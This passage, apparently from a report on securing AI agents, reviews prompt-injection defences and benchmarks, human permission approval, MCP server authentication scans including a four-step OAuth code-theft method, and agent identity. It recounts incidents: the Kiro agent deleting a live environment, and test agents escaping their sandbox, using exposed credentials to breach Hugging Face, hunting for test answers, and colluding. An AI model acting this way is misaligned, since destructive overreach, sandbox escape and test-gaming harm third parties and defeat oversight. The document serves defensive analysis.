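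Refusing every expansion made the agent slightly safer. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had far less to read than someone who approves every tool call. But the reviewer also removed any inappropriate rules, which takes more care than approving a tool call.

Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that included this information reduced attack success to zero. The chair company is well placed to write such rules because it already keeps a list of approved suppliers.

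Later comparisons have not always tested the same version of Progent. *AgentCap* restored two travel attacks that Progent's released code had disabled. *Evolution Under Fire* ran Progent on AgentDyn with rule updates turned off, which was the default setting there. This puts Progent at a disadvantage because its design depends on updates, especially when most of the tasks are open-ended.

### Guardrails that rely on a model's judgment

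In Progent, a model writes rules that ordinary software applies, whereas a guardrail model judges each tool call itself. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model called TS-Guard. It reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed call, then decides whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. A second component, TS-Flow, gives the agent this assessment so it can try something else.

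| Defence | Benchmark and agent's model | Attack success, without → with | Task completion, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| TS-Guard with TS-Flow | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 56.2% → 1.2% | 26.9% → 42.8% |
| TS-Guard with TS-Flow | AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6% → 1.8% | 42.6% → 42.7% |
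| TS-Guard, ending the task at an alarm | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 56.2% → under 1% | 26.9% → 20.8% |

The table doesn't show that either system is better, because the two papers' set-ups clearly differed. Even without a defence, attack success against GPT-4o on AgentDojo was 39.9 percent in one paper and 56.2 percent in the other.

In *ToolSafe*, the same guardrail model lowered task completion when an alarm ended the task, and raised it when the agent got feedback and could continue. More detailed feedback also made attacks less likely to succeed. On ASB, attacks that reached a Qwen2.5-14B agent through outside material succeeded 86.5 percent of the time without a guardrail, 26.0 percent when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0 percent when it received the full assessment. The guardrail was trained on other parts of ASB, which may have improved these results.

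This result supports explaining refusals to the agent, as Tiffany and colleagues do in Sapien. It doesn't settle their disagreement with Millstone and colleagues, because the attackers in this test did not try to learn the rules from refusals.

A guardrail model also makes mistakes in both directions. Mou and colleagues tested several on 1,220 recorded AgentDojo steps, of which 352 were unsafe. Their published rates imply these counts:

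| Guardrail model | Unsafe steps missed, of 352 | Safe steps flagged, of 868 |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 37 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | about 540 |

GPT-4o caught every dangerous step, but only by flagging most of the safe ones as dangerous too. A procurement agent with such a guardrail would get little done. A written rule that compares two amounts, such as 5,600 and 6,000, avoids these errors, but it cannot check whether an email suits the employee's task. A company could sensibly use rules for amounts and recipients, and a guardrail model for questions it cannot turn into rules.

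In *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise risky actions when there is no attacker. Annotators labelled 4,939 actions on 193 real websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a cart is low-risk, while sending an email or deleting an account is high-risk. Leading models at the time labelled less than 60 percent of actions correctly on average, and recognised less than 60 percent of the high-risk ones.

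Training a small model on some of these examples raised its accuracy from 37 to 80 percent, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20 to 76 percent. On social and entertainment sites, which were not in its training data, it caught 67 percent. Zheng and colleagues consider catching even 95 percent of high-risk actions too low a rate for financial transactions, since one in twenty would get through.

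The models also raised false alarms, such as labeling a "Checkout" button high-risk even where clicking it did not yet place an order. An employee would then have to approve the chairs before seeing the final price and delivery date. Newer models may well do better on all of this. The test measured only the models' risk labels, not how much work an agent would complete with such a guardrail.

### When attackers can adapt

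Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. A developer can improve a defence until it handles the whole set, but a real attacker can study the defence and change the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any given attack but is still weak. In their tests, using the best of four known attacks for each case raised attack success by about 10 percentage points. *NetInjectBench* (2026) cites later work in which adaptive attacks got past several existing defences. An attack success rate of 1 percent on AgentDojo is therefore better read as a result against those attacks than as an estimate of the company's risk.

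Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each planted quote had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 would work would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since one that fails will often fail again if repeated, but an attacker who varies them has a higher chance of success than the benchmark's rate.

A stricter test keeps some attacks secret from the developer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one for the company's programming agent, whose auto mode uses a classifier to judge commands so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The safety company Apollo Research showed Anthropic some attacks that the classifier had missed, and Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that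 the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those that the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the classifier explains little of this result, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, automatic review cut attack success from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the models tested faced attacks designed for it.

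### What people approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice harmful requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command.

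Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The testers' attention also faded, and their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

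Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, so it had a stake in this result. The testers had none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic gives no matching figure for how many harmless commands the classifier blocked, so the comparison covers only one of the two measures needed to test a defence. The gap is still so large that a company should not count on an employee to notice one bad command among dozens of requests.

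Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

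One group of participants approved or refused each of the agent's actions. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. A third group first chose whether the agent could always act, had to ask, or could never act in each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Own rules |
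|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unnecessary actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules received seven fewer requests on average, but they blocked fewer of the unnecessary actions. In 114 of 140 cases, they had chosen "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they then usually said yes. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. People in all three groups said they felt in control.

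The model referred all seven unnecessary actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Better detection would not have prevented those approvals.

Some of the approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a step beyond the task that many travellers would welcome. The study was also limited because participants could not lose real money or messages. Assignment was not fully random, since Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with its own rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group's result differed reliably from that of the group that approved everything, but not from that of the group with the model.

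Even a "never" rule depends on software correctly identifying what each tool does. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort tools into categories based on their descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the model's classifications let through 14 percent of the tools that should have been blocked and blocked 4 percent of those that should have been allowed.

Fewer requests therefore do not guarantee better decisions, but asking people to review whole plans might help. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. This may be because a plan shows how the steps fit together, although people may also reject plans simply because they would do the work differently. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews with a survey, software practitioners cared whether an action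 matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could find out afterwards what had happened. They watched the agent less closely when they were tired or short of time.

The procurement agent could therefore ask the employee once to approve the whole purchase, instead of interrupting for each search and email. Its policy engine would still have to block actions outside the approved plan. Adding detail to approval requests may not be enough on its own, because Yan's requests already described the data, recipient or amount in plain language. Neither experiment tested the fuller approval screen that Surapani and colleagues recommend, which also shows what influenced the action.

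### What the benchmarks miss

AgentDojo's tasks need at most 18 tool calls, whereas Kaptein and colleagues report agents taking thousands of steps. AgentDojo also starts each task afresh, so an instruction planted during one task cannot stay in the agent's memory and affect a later one. *INFUSE* (2026) measures how attack success changes as the agent takes more steps. It has 40 software tasks, some of which cover several stages of building and deploying a program. A task can also be long in elapsed time, as when a purchasing agent has to chase a delivery two weeks after the order.

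Tests with several agents usually have them all work for the same person or organization. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) divides AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents and extends CaMeL to cover them. Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a coordinator with six sub-agents, all working for one user. Negotiation between a chair company's agent and its supplier's agent would be different, because the companies have separate rules and records and the supplier's agent would be trying to get a higher price.

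AgentDojo also has no separate score for harm that occurs without an attacker. If the model garbled a number and ordered four hundred chairs, the benchmark would count a failed task, just as if the agent had ordered none. WebGuard and Yan's study cover mistakes and unnecessary actions, but WebGuard scores labels on single clicks and Yan's agent followed a script.

These scores also do not cover identity or logging. An agent could sign in with an employee's password and keep no records without changing its completion or attack success rates. Koch proposes that evaluations also test whether an outsider can later establish which policy applied, whether the guardrail ran, and who was responsible for the decision.

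Dai and colleagues have done some testing of logs, using altered records. Their experiments resemble a benchmark's harm score, but they do not measure how much work the logging slows down or prevents.

Researchers could run a comparable test of identity by sending a supplier's system a mix of valid, expired, stolen and over-limit tokens, then counting the bad orders it accepts and the good ones it refuses. They could also withdraw an agent's token halfway through a task and count the actions the agent still completes, both alone and with sub-agents, a second company's token or an old API key.

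## What deployed agents and their operators have in place

Checking whether deployed systems require a token at all takes much less preparation than testing how well a supplier's system handles stolen or expired ones. Researchers have connected to public servers, read what developers publish about their agents, and surveyed the companies that run them.

The results are easy to misread, because a control that is offered may not be switched on or effective. Suppose the software behind the procurement agent can hold large orders for approval. The feature is available to every customer, but it is switched on only if the chair company has set a threshold, and effective only if it stops the order for four hundred chairs.

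| Method | Offered? | Switched on? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a product's documents | Yes, if the developer describes the feature | Only the default setting | No |
| Reading source code | Yes | No | No |
| Connecting to a live server | In part | Yes, on that day | Only if the researcher tries to get past the control |
| Counting requests to websites | No | Yes, for agents that identify themselves | No |
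| Surveying organisations | What respondents believe | What respondents believe | What respondents believe |

### What developers disclose about thirty agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, as of 31 December 2025. They chose these from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be publicly available and handle general tasks with limited supervision. It also had to attract wide interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 are enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. The chair company would probably build its procurement agent on an enterprise platform.

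Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23 percent responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 items concern safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries. The share without public information was 66 percent for enterprise platforms, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat applications.

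| Documented feature | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on tools' permissions and actions, in consumer products | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection, in consumer products | 7 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Summaries of its reasoning, without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
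| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

The nine agents without documented guardrails may still have some. A developer might keep a defence secret so that attackers can't study it, or not bother to write about it. But a customer choosing between products has little besides the documentation to judge them by, and 25 of the 30 developers' entries contain no results from internal safety tests.

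A documented feature may also do less than its name suggests. On some enterprise platforms, operators can stop one agent only by stopping all of them or withdrawing the whole deployment, so the chair company would have to halt all its agents to cancel one order. Four products that run autonomously have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

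HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, though the person building the agent can change this setting. Agents that start automatically, for example when a database changes, can run in the background without approval. The index records the approval default but can't show how many customers have changed it.

Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety items only for Claude Code, and on one item each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI. These counts show how much each developer discloses, which may not match how strong its safeguards are.

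### How agents identify themselves to websites

If the procurement agent shops through a supplier's website, the supplier may want to know that its customer is software. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the program. Seven of the 30 agents have a stable string and a published range of internet addresses. Any program can copy the string, so careful website operators also check that the request came from one of those addresses. Six other agents use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses.

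Some of this resemblance may be accidental, since an agent that runs inside Chrome on an employee's laptop will look like Chrome. But Browser Use, one of the indexed products, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

Developers and websites disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an agent fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant and so need not obey robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported that Perplexity was also using undeclared crawlers with generic identifiers to avoid blocks. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells tools for managing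 such traffic, but websites have their own reason to want to know who is visiting.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal developed at the IETF, would replace the easily copied string with a signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a published IETF standard, and works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs part of each request, including the name of the website and an expiry time, and states where to find the public key.
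3. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides what to allow.

A program that copies the user-agent string can't produce the signature without the private key, and a signature made for the furniture dealer's website won't work on the lamp dealer's. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its requests.

The signature identifies the agent's operator, which is OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent. The furniture dealer would learn that the visitor was a genuine ChatGPT Agent, but not that it was buying for the chair company or had a limit of 6,000 euros. To learn that, the dealer would still need something like a delegation token. The signature also does not have to cover the contents of the order, so it does not by itself prove how many chairs the agent requested.

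The share of visits that are signed may differ from the share of agents that sign, which is one in 30, because ChatGPT Agent may make far more or far fewer requests than a little-used enterprise product. A network operator such as Cloudflare is well placed to count signed requests, but it would struggle to calculate their share of all agent traffic. With invented numbers, suppose it sees 1,000 signed visits and 1,000 from agents that identify themselves without a signature. Signed visits are then half of the agent traffic it can recognise. If another 8,000 visits come from agents that look like Chrome, the true share is a tenth. The operator would have to estimate those hidden visits, and an error in that estimate could easily outweigh the benefit of counting signatures exactly.

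### Scans of public MCP servers

MCP servers are easier to measure than visiting agents, because a researcher can contact them. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched for servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems. They sent each of 28,715 candidates the message that opens an MCP session, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

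Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) required no authentication to use their tools. Another 2,312 (29.00 percent) relied on static tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned candidates from eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories, on 15, 18, 21 and 24 July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them more closely.

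| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers without OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| Servers without any authentication | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464, on 21 July |

Padilla found a higher share of servers without OAuth, 91.8 percent, but a lower share that were completely open. One likely reason for the high figure is that Padilla's tests excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error. This would have removed servers that required a valid token from the start, so the figure probably overstates how rare OAuth is. The two studies also found their servers in different ways, and neither took a random sample of the more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints that the internet scanning company Censys detected in May.

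MCP makes authorization optional, and some servers may reasonably be open, such as one that lets anyone search a supplier's catalogue. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random appeared to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 internal business records with customers' names and contact details. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run commands on a server's operating system without access controls. Tools like these are a bigger concern for a company than the overall share of open servers.

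A percentage of servers also counts an abandoned weekend project the same as a bank's payment server, so it can't be read as a percentage of companies or of use. Zhou and colleagues removed 387 duplicates, such as several copies of one deployment, from the 1,118 OAuth servers they considered for further tests. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of the code behind 14,353 servers in an MCP registry, shows that many of them get little attention. In its August 2026 snapshot, the median server had one star, which developers use to bookmark a project, and 7,156 had none.

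The study analyzed the servers' code without running or contacting the servers, so it reports signs of risk instead of confirmed weaknesses. An administrator might have put an open server behind a company login, which its code would not show. Across the whole registry, 41 percent of servers had published more than one version, so a company that approves a server may later be using different code.

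Servers also appear and disappear quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review, but a missing response doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the server. Its owner may have shut down an experiment, or it may have been briefly offline or slow to answer.

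Neither scan covers servers inside company networks or servers that run on an employee's own computer and accept no outside connections. The chair company's purchasing system would probably be in one of these groups.

### Whether the login works

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well OAuth worked on 119 servers. All 119 had at least one flaw, and together they had 325.

The most common flaw involved the automatic registration of new clients, which South had also criticised. A program that registers gives a return address for the one-time code. On 114 of the 119 servers, an anonymous program could register any return address it liked. An attacker could use this in four steps:

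1. Register a program whose return address belongs to the attacker.
2. Send an employee a link to the server's real login page.
3. Wait for the employee to sign in and agree, which sends the code to the attacker.
4. Exchange the code for a token and use the employee's account.

PKCE, the check that makes an intercepted code useless, doesn't help here because the attacker started the request and so holds the secret that goes with it. PKCE does protect against other thefts, but 81 of the servers accepted requests that omitted or weakened it. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show the return address, so even a careful employee could not tell that the code was going to the attacker.

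These results may not apply to every OAuth server for MCP. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with automatic registration, and they excluded 316 with strict enterprise access controls because they could not get in. The remaining servers were easier for a stranger to register with, which probably made flaws more common among them. The researchers confirmed each weakness by hand and obtained nine entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, but they did not take over real accounts.

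Zhou and colleagues removed 32 servers that advertised OAuth but required no authentication in practice. Padilla found that servers with static tokens often accepted predictable or empty values. A questionnaire would probably record such a server as protected, since its owner could truthfully say it uses tokens.

### What frameworks and identity products leave to the deployer

A company that builds its own agent usually starts with a framework, a software library that runs the loop of model and tool calls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares the controls that five frameworks included as of October 2026 with the controls the deployer has to add.

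| Framework | Controls supplied | Controls the deployer must add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks on inputs and outputs, tracing, a defined way to hand a task to another agent | Narrower authority at each handoff, checks on actions, a full record |
| LangGraph | Saved checkpoints, pauses before or after a step, replay | Rules on authority, the origin of stored information, budgets for more than the number of steps |
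| CrewAI | Roles for agents, a fixed order or hierarchy of work | Agent identity, a check on actions, protection against text planted in role descriptions |
| AutoGen and AG2 | Rules for conversations between agents, a sandbox for code | Traces that connect those conversations, narrower authority at each handoff |
| Claude Agent SDK | Permissions, limits on capabilities, trust settings for MCP | A full record, narrower authority between agents |

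This comparison is based on reading about the frameworks' features without testing them, and frameworks change every few months. The chair company can still use it to see what work it would have to do itself. For example, LangGraph can pause before the step that places an order, but the company has to decide who may approve the order and write the rule for when to pause.

None of the five automatically narrows the authority an agent passes on when it hands a task to another agent. If the procurement agent passes the chair order to a sub-agent, the company's own code has to keep the sub-agent's spending within 6,000 euros.

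The book illustrates the cost of leaving this out with invented percentages. Suppose that at each handoff there is an 8 percent chance that the next agent receives more authority than it should. After eight handoffs, the chance that the final action exceeds the original authority is

1 − (1 − 0.08)⁸ ≈ 0.487, or 48.7 percent.

If software refuses 95 percent of these expansions at each handoff, the chance of one getting through at a given handoff falls from 8 to 0.4 percent. The chance of at least one getting through across all eight handoffs falls to 1 − (1 − 0.004)⁸, or about 3.2 percent. A final check that catches 90 percent of the remaining bad actions lowers that to about 0.3 percent. The calculation assumes that handoffs fail independently, which would not hold if one planted line travelled through all eight agents. It also leaves out agents that stay within their authority but misunderstand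 the task, which the book treats as a separate problem that permissions do not solve. Even so, the arithmetic is a good reason not to use several agents where one would do.

Companies can buy products that fill some of these gaps. In April 2026, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung reviewed about 80 sources on agent identity, including products and standards, in *AI Identity*. Saviynt and Astrix help a company find and manage the accounts that belong to software. HashiCorp's Vault can accept an agent's SPIFFE identity and give it access to stored credentials, while HUMAN Security's AgenticTrust helps a website decide which agents to let in. Otsuka and colleagues found no single product that covers registering an agent, authorizing its actions and accounting for its behaviour. The products also use incompatible credentials and different delegation rules, so a company that buys several may have to connect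 them itself.

They rated the standards as well.

| Standard | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Ready for production | Identify software but do not authorize it |
| OAuth 2.0 | Partial | No support for longer chains of delegation |
| MCP | Partial | Leaves identity to other standards |
| Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents | Partial | Gaps in token lifetimes, scopes and consent |
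| SAML, an older standard for company logins | Unsuitable | Assumes a person at a browser |

The top rating is a little generous to WIMSE, which still consists of working-group drafts. But at least one large firm, the payments company Block, runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

Otsuka and colleagues also object that an agent that signs in to an MCP server gains access to every tool on it, because the protocol doesn't require a separate check for each tool. A supplier that wants to open its catalogue widely but restrict ordering has to add that check itself. A scan that checks for a login therefore doesn't measure what an agent can do after signing in.

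The large cloud and chip companies have started to sell controls too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives Microsoft Entra Agent ID as an example of a platform that identifies agents and manages them over their lifetime. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, runs each agent in a sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave it.

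Blycha and colleagues argue that such tools can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. They have an interest in stressing this gap because they are promoting their own system for registering agents to legal persons. The distinction is still useful, because an identity platform could show that an administrator let the procurement agent place orders even if the administrator had no right to commit the company's money.

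### What companies report about themselves

Surveys can cover private systems that researchers can't scan. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That could mean anything from one engineer's trial to an agent that pays thousands of invoices. The result indicates how many companies might need controls, but it doesn't measure how many have them. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the survey, caution that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

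The figures on identity are harder to assess. Otsuka and colleagues write that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right and that 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys. They take these numbers from another report and don't give the sponsor, sample or question wording. They describe the remaining organisations as using either shared keys or people's credentials, but one company can do both and also give some of its agents their own identities. Without the question wording, a reader can't tell whether respondents had to choose one answer.

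They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities at companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. The analysis counted accounts, so the result doesn't depend on what respondents believe. It shows that companies already had a great many software accounts to manage. But these include the accounts of ordinary scripts and other programs, so the ratio is little help in estimating how many belong to agents.

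The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body whose members include security vendors, reported that 68 percent of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from agent activity. That difficulty is plausible wherever agents use employees' logins. But the survey measured what respondents believed about their own organisations. A respondent in the security department may not know that the purchasing team keeps the harness's record of tool calls, or may be confident about logs that nobody has checked.

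Security vendors have a reason to publish alarming figures, because they sell products to fix the problem. That incentive can influence whom they survey, how they phrase the questions and which answer they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the figures false. If finding out whether an agent placed a particular order takes an afternoon, a manager at the chair company could truthfully answer no to "Can you clearly distinguish agents from people in your logs?" and yes to "Could you find out whether an agent placed a particular order?"

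The scans are a partial check on the surveys. Zhou and colleagues, university researchers with no security product to sell, found static tokens or keys on 29 percent of public MCP servers and no authentication on another 41 percent. These are shares of servers, so they cannot confirm a figure for organisations, but they make it plausible that weak credentials are common.

A better survey would test whether companies can tell agents from people, instead of asking whether they think they can. Each company could pick twenty recent orders, have its staff use only the logs to mark which ones an agent had placed, and compare the answers with the harness's records. This would take more time than a questionnaire, and companies with poor logs might decline to take part.

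## What incidents revealed about identity, permissions and logs

Surveys can miss companies with poor logs because those companies can decline to take part, but incidents happen to them too. Four recent cases involved Amazon's cloud business, the AI platform Hugging Face, an Australian government portal and Anthropic's own tests. The useful questions about each case are whose credentials the agent used, what let it act, which record revealed the incident, how long people waited to hear about it, and what changed afterwards.

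In the Amazon case, engineers were using the product for ordinary work, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were undergoing cybersecurity evaluations. Evaluators often give agents hacking tasks and switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The chair company can therefore learn more from the Amazon case about how its own procurement agent might go wrong. The evaluation cases matter more to organisations that test agents, and to outsiders whose systems those agents might reach.

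### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing service was disrupted for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The article summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four unnamed people. Amazon says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

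Amazon blames the incident on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and calls the involvement of an AI tool a coincidence. It says the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

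These accounts are compatible. In both, Kiro could delete the environment because the engineer had permission to. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done this by hand, but an engineer asked to fix a fault might well have chosen something less drastic. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but that doesn't settle whether mistakes made with them are more serious.

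The engineer had too much access, but separate, narrower permissions for Kiro that barred it from deleting a live environment would still have prevented the outage.

A second person's approval might also have prevented the deletion. Anthropic's testers usually missed the one dangerous command among many requests, but a colleague asked to approve the deletion of a live system has an easier decision. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Both statements could be true if the engineers had changed the default or approved the work in advance.

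Identity and logging could only have documented this outage, not prevented it. Customers would notice a broken service without an audit, and AWS evidently worked out what Kiro had done, because it wrote an internal report. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published that report, so outsiders have to choose between the company's statement and the accounts of four anonymous sources.

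AWS has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, along with staff training. A company could sensibly add peer review after a purely human mistake, so The Decoder's suggestion that this conflicts with Amazon's claim of user error seems a little unfair. A more serious concern is that peer review alone leaves the agent with all its operator's permissions once a colleague approves. According to TechRadar's sources, Amazon wants 80 percent of its developers to use AI tools at least once a week, so agents could end up with the permissions of a great many people.

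### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

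The agents used other people's credentials. OpenAI identified third parties whose publicly exposed credentials had helped the agents carry out the attack. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Inside Hugging Face, the agents obtained a shared credential with full administrator rights, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. None of the owners had delegated anything to an OpenAI agent, but a system that checks only whether a credential is valid cannot detect the lack of delegation.

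Agent IDs would probably not have prevented the attack. An agent that is breaking in has no reason to present its ID, and Hugging Face could hardly turn away every visitor without one. Strict limits on the test environment's network connections could have prevented it, if the agents had found no way around them. Narrower permissions on Hugging Face's shared credential would have limited the damage. If the third parties had revoked their exposed credentials earlier, the agents would have had fewer options.

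Hugging Face discovered the breach from its own security records. It used a language model to pick out significant signals from routine activity, and several of these signals together revealed the intrusion, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

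Those records showed the intruder's actions but not its identity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly described the intruder as an autonomous agent system that had reached internal datasets and several service credentials. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company could not yet say which model was behind it.

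OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. After an internal investigation, it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI dates the discovery to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. The chair company and its supplier would have the same difficulty if each held half of a trace and neither knew whom to contact.

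Axios reports that warning signs appeared weeks before the breach, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That would have required a person or software to recognise what the signals meant. A tamper-evident log would not have helped with this, because nobody had altered the record.

Speed also mattered. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of 2.7 a minute. At that rate, a token that stayed valid for an hour after it was withdrawn would have allowed about 160 more actions.

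The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

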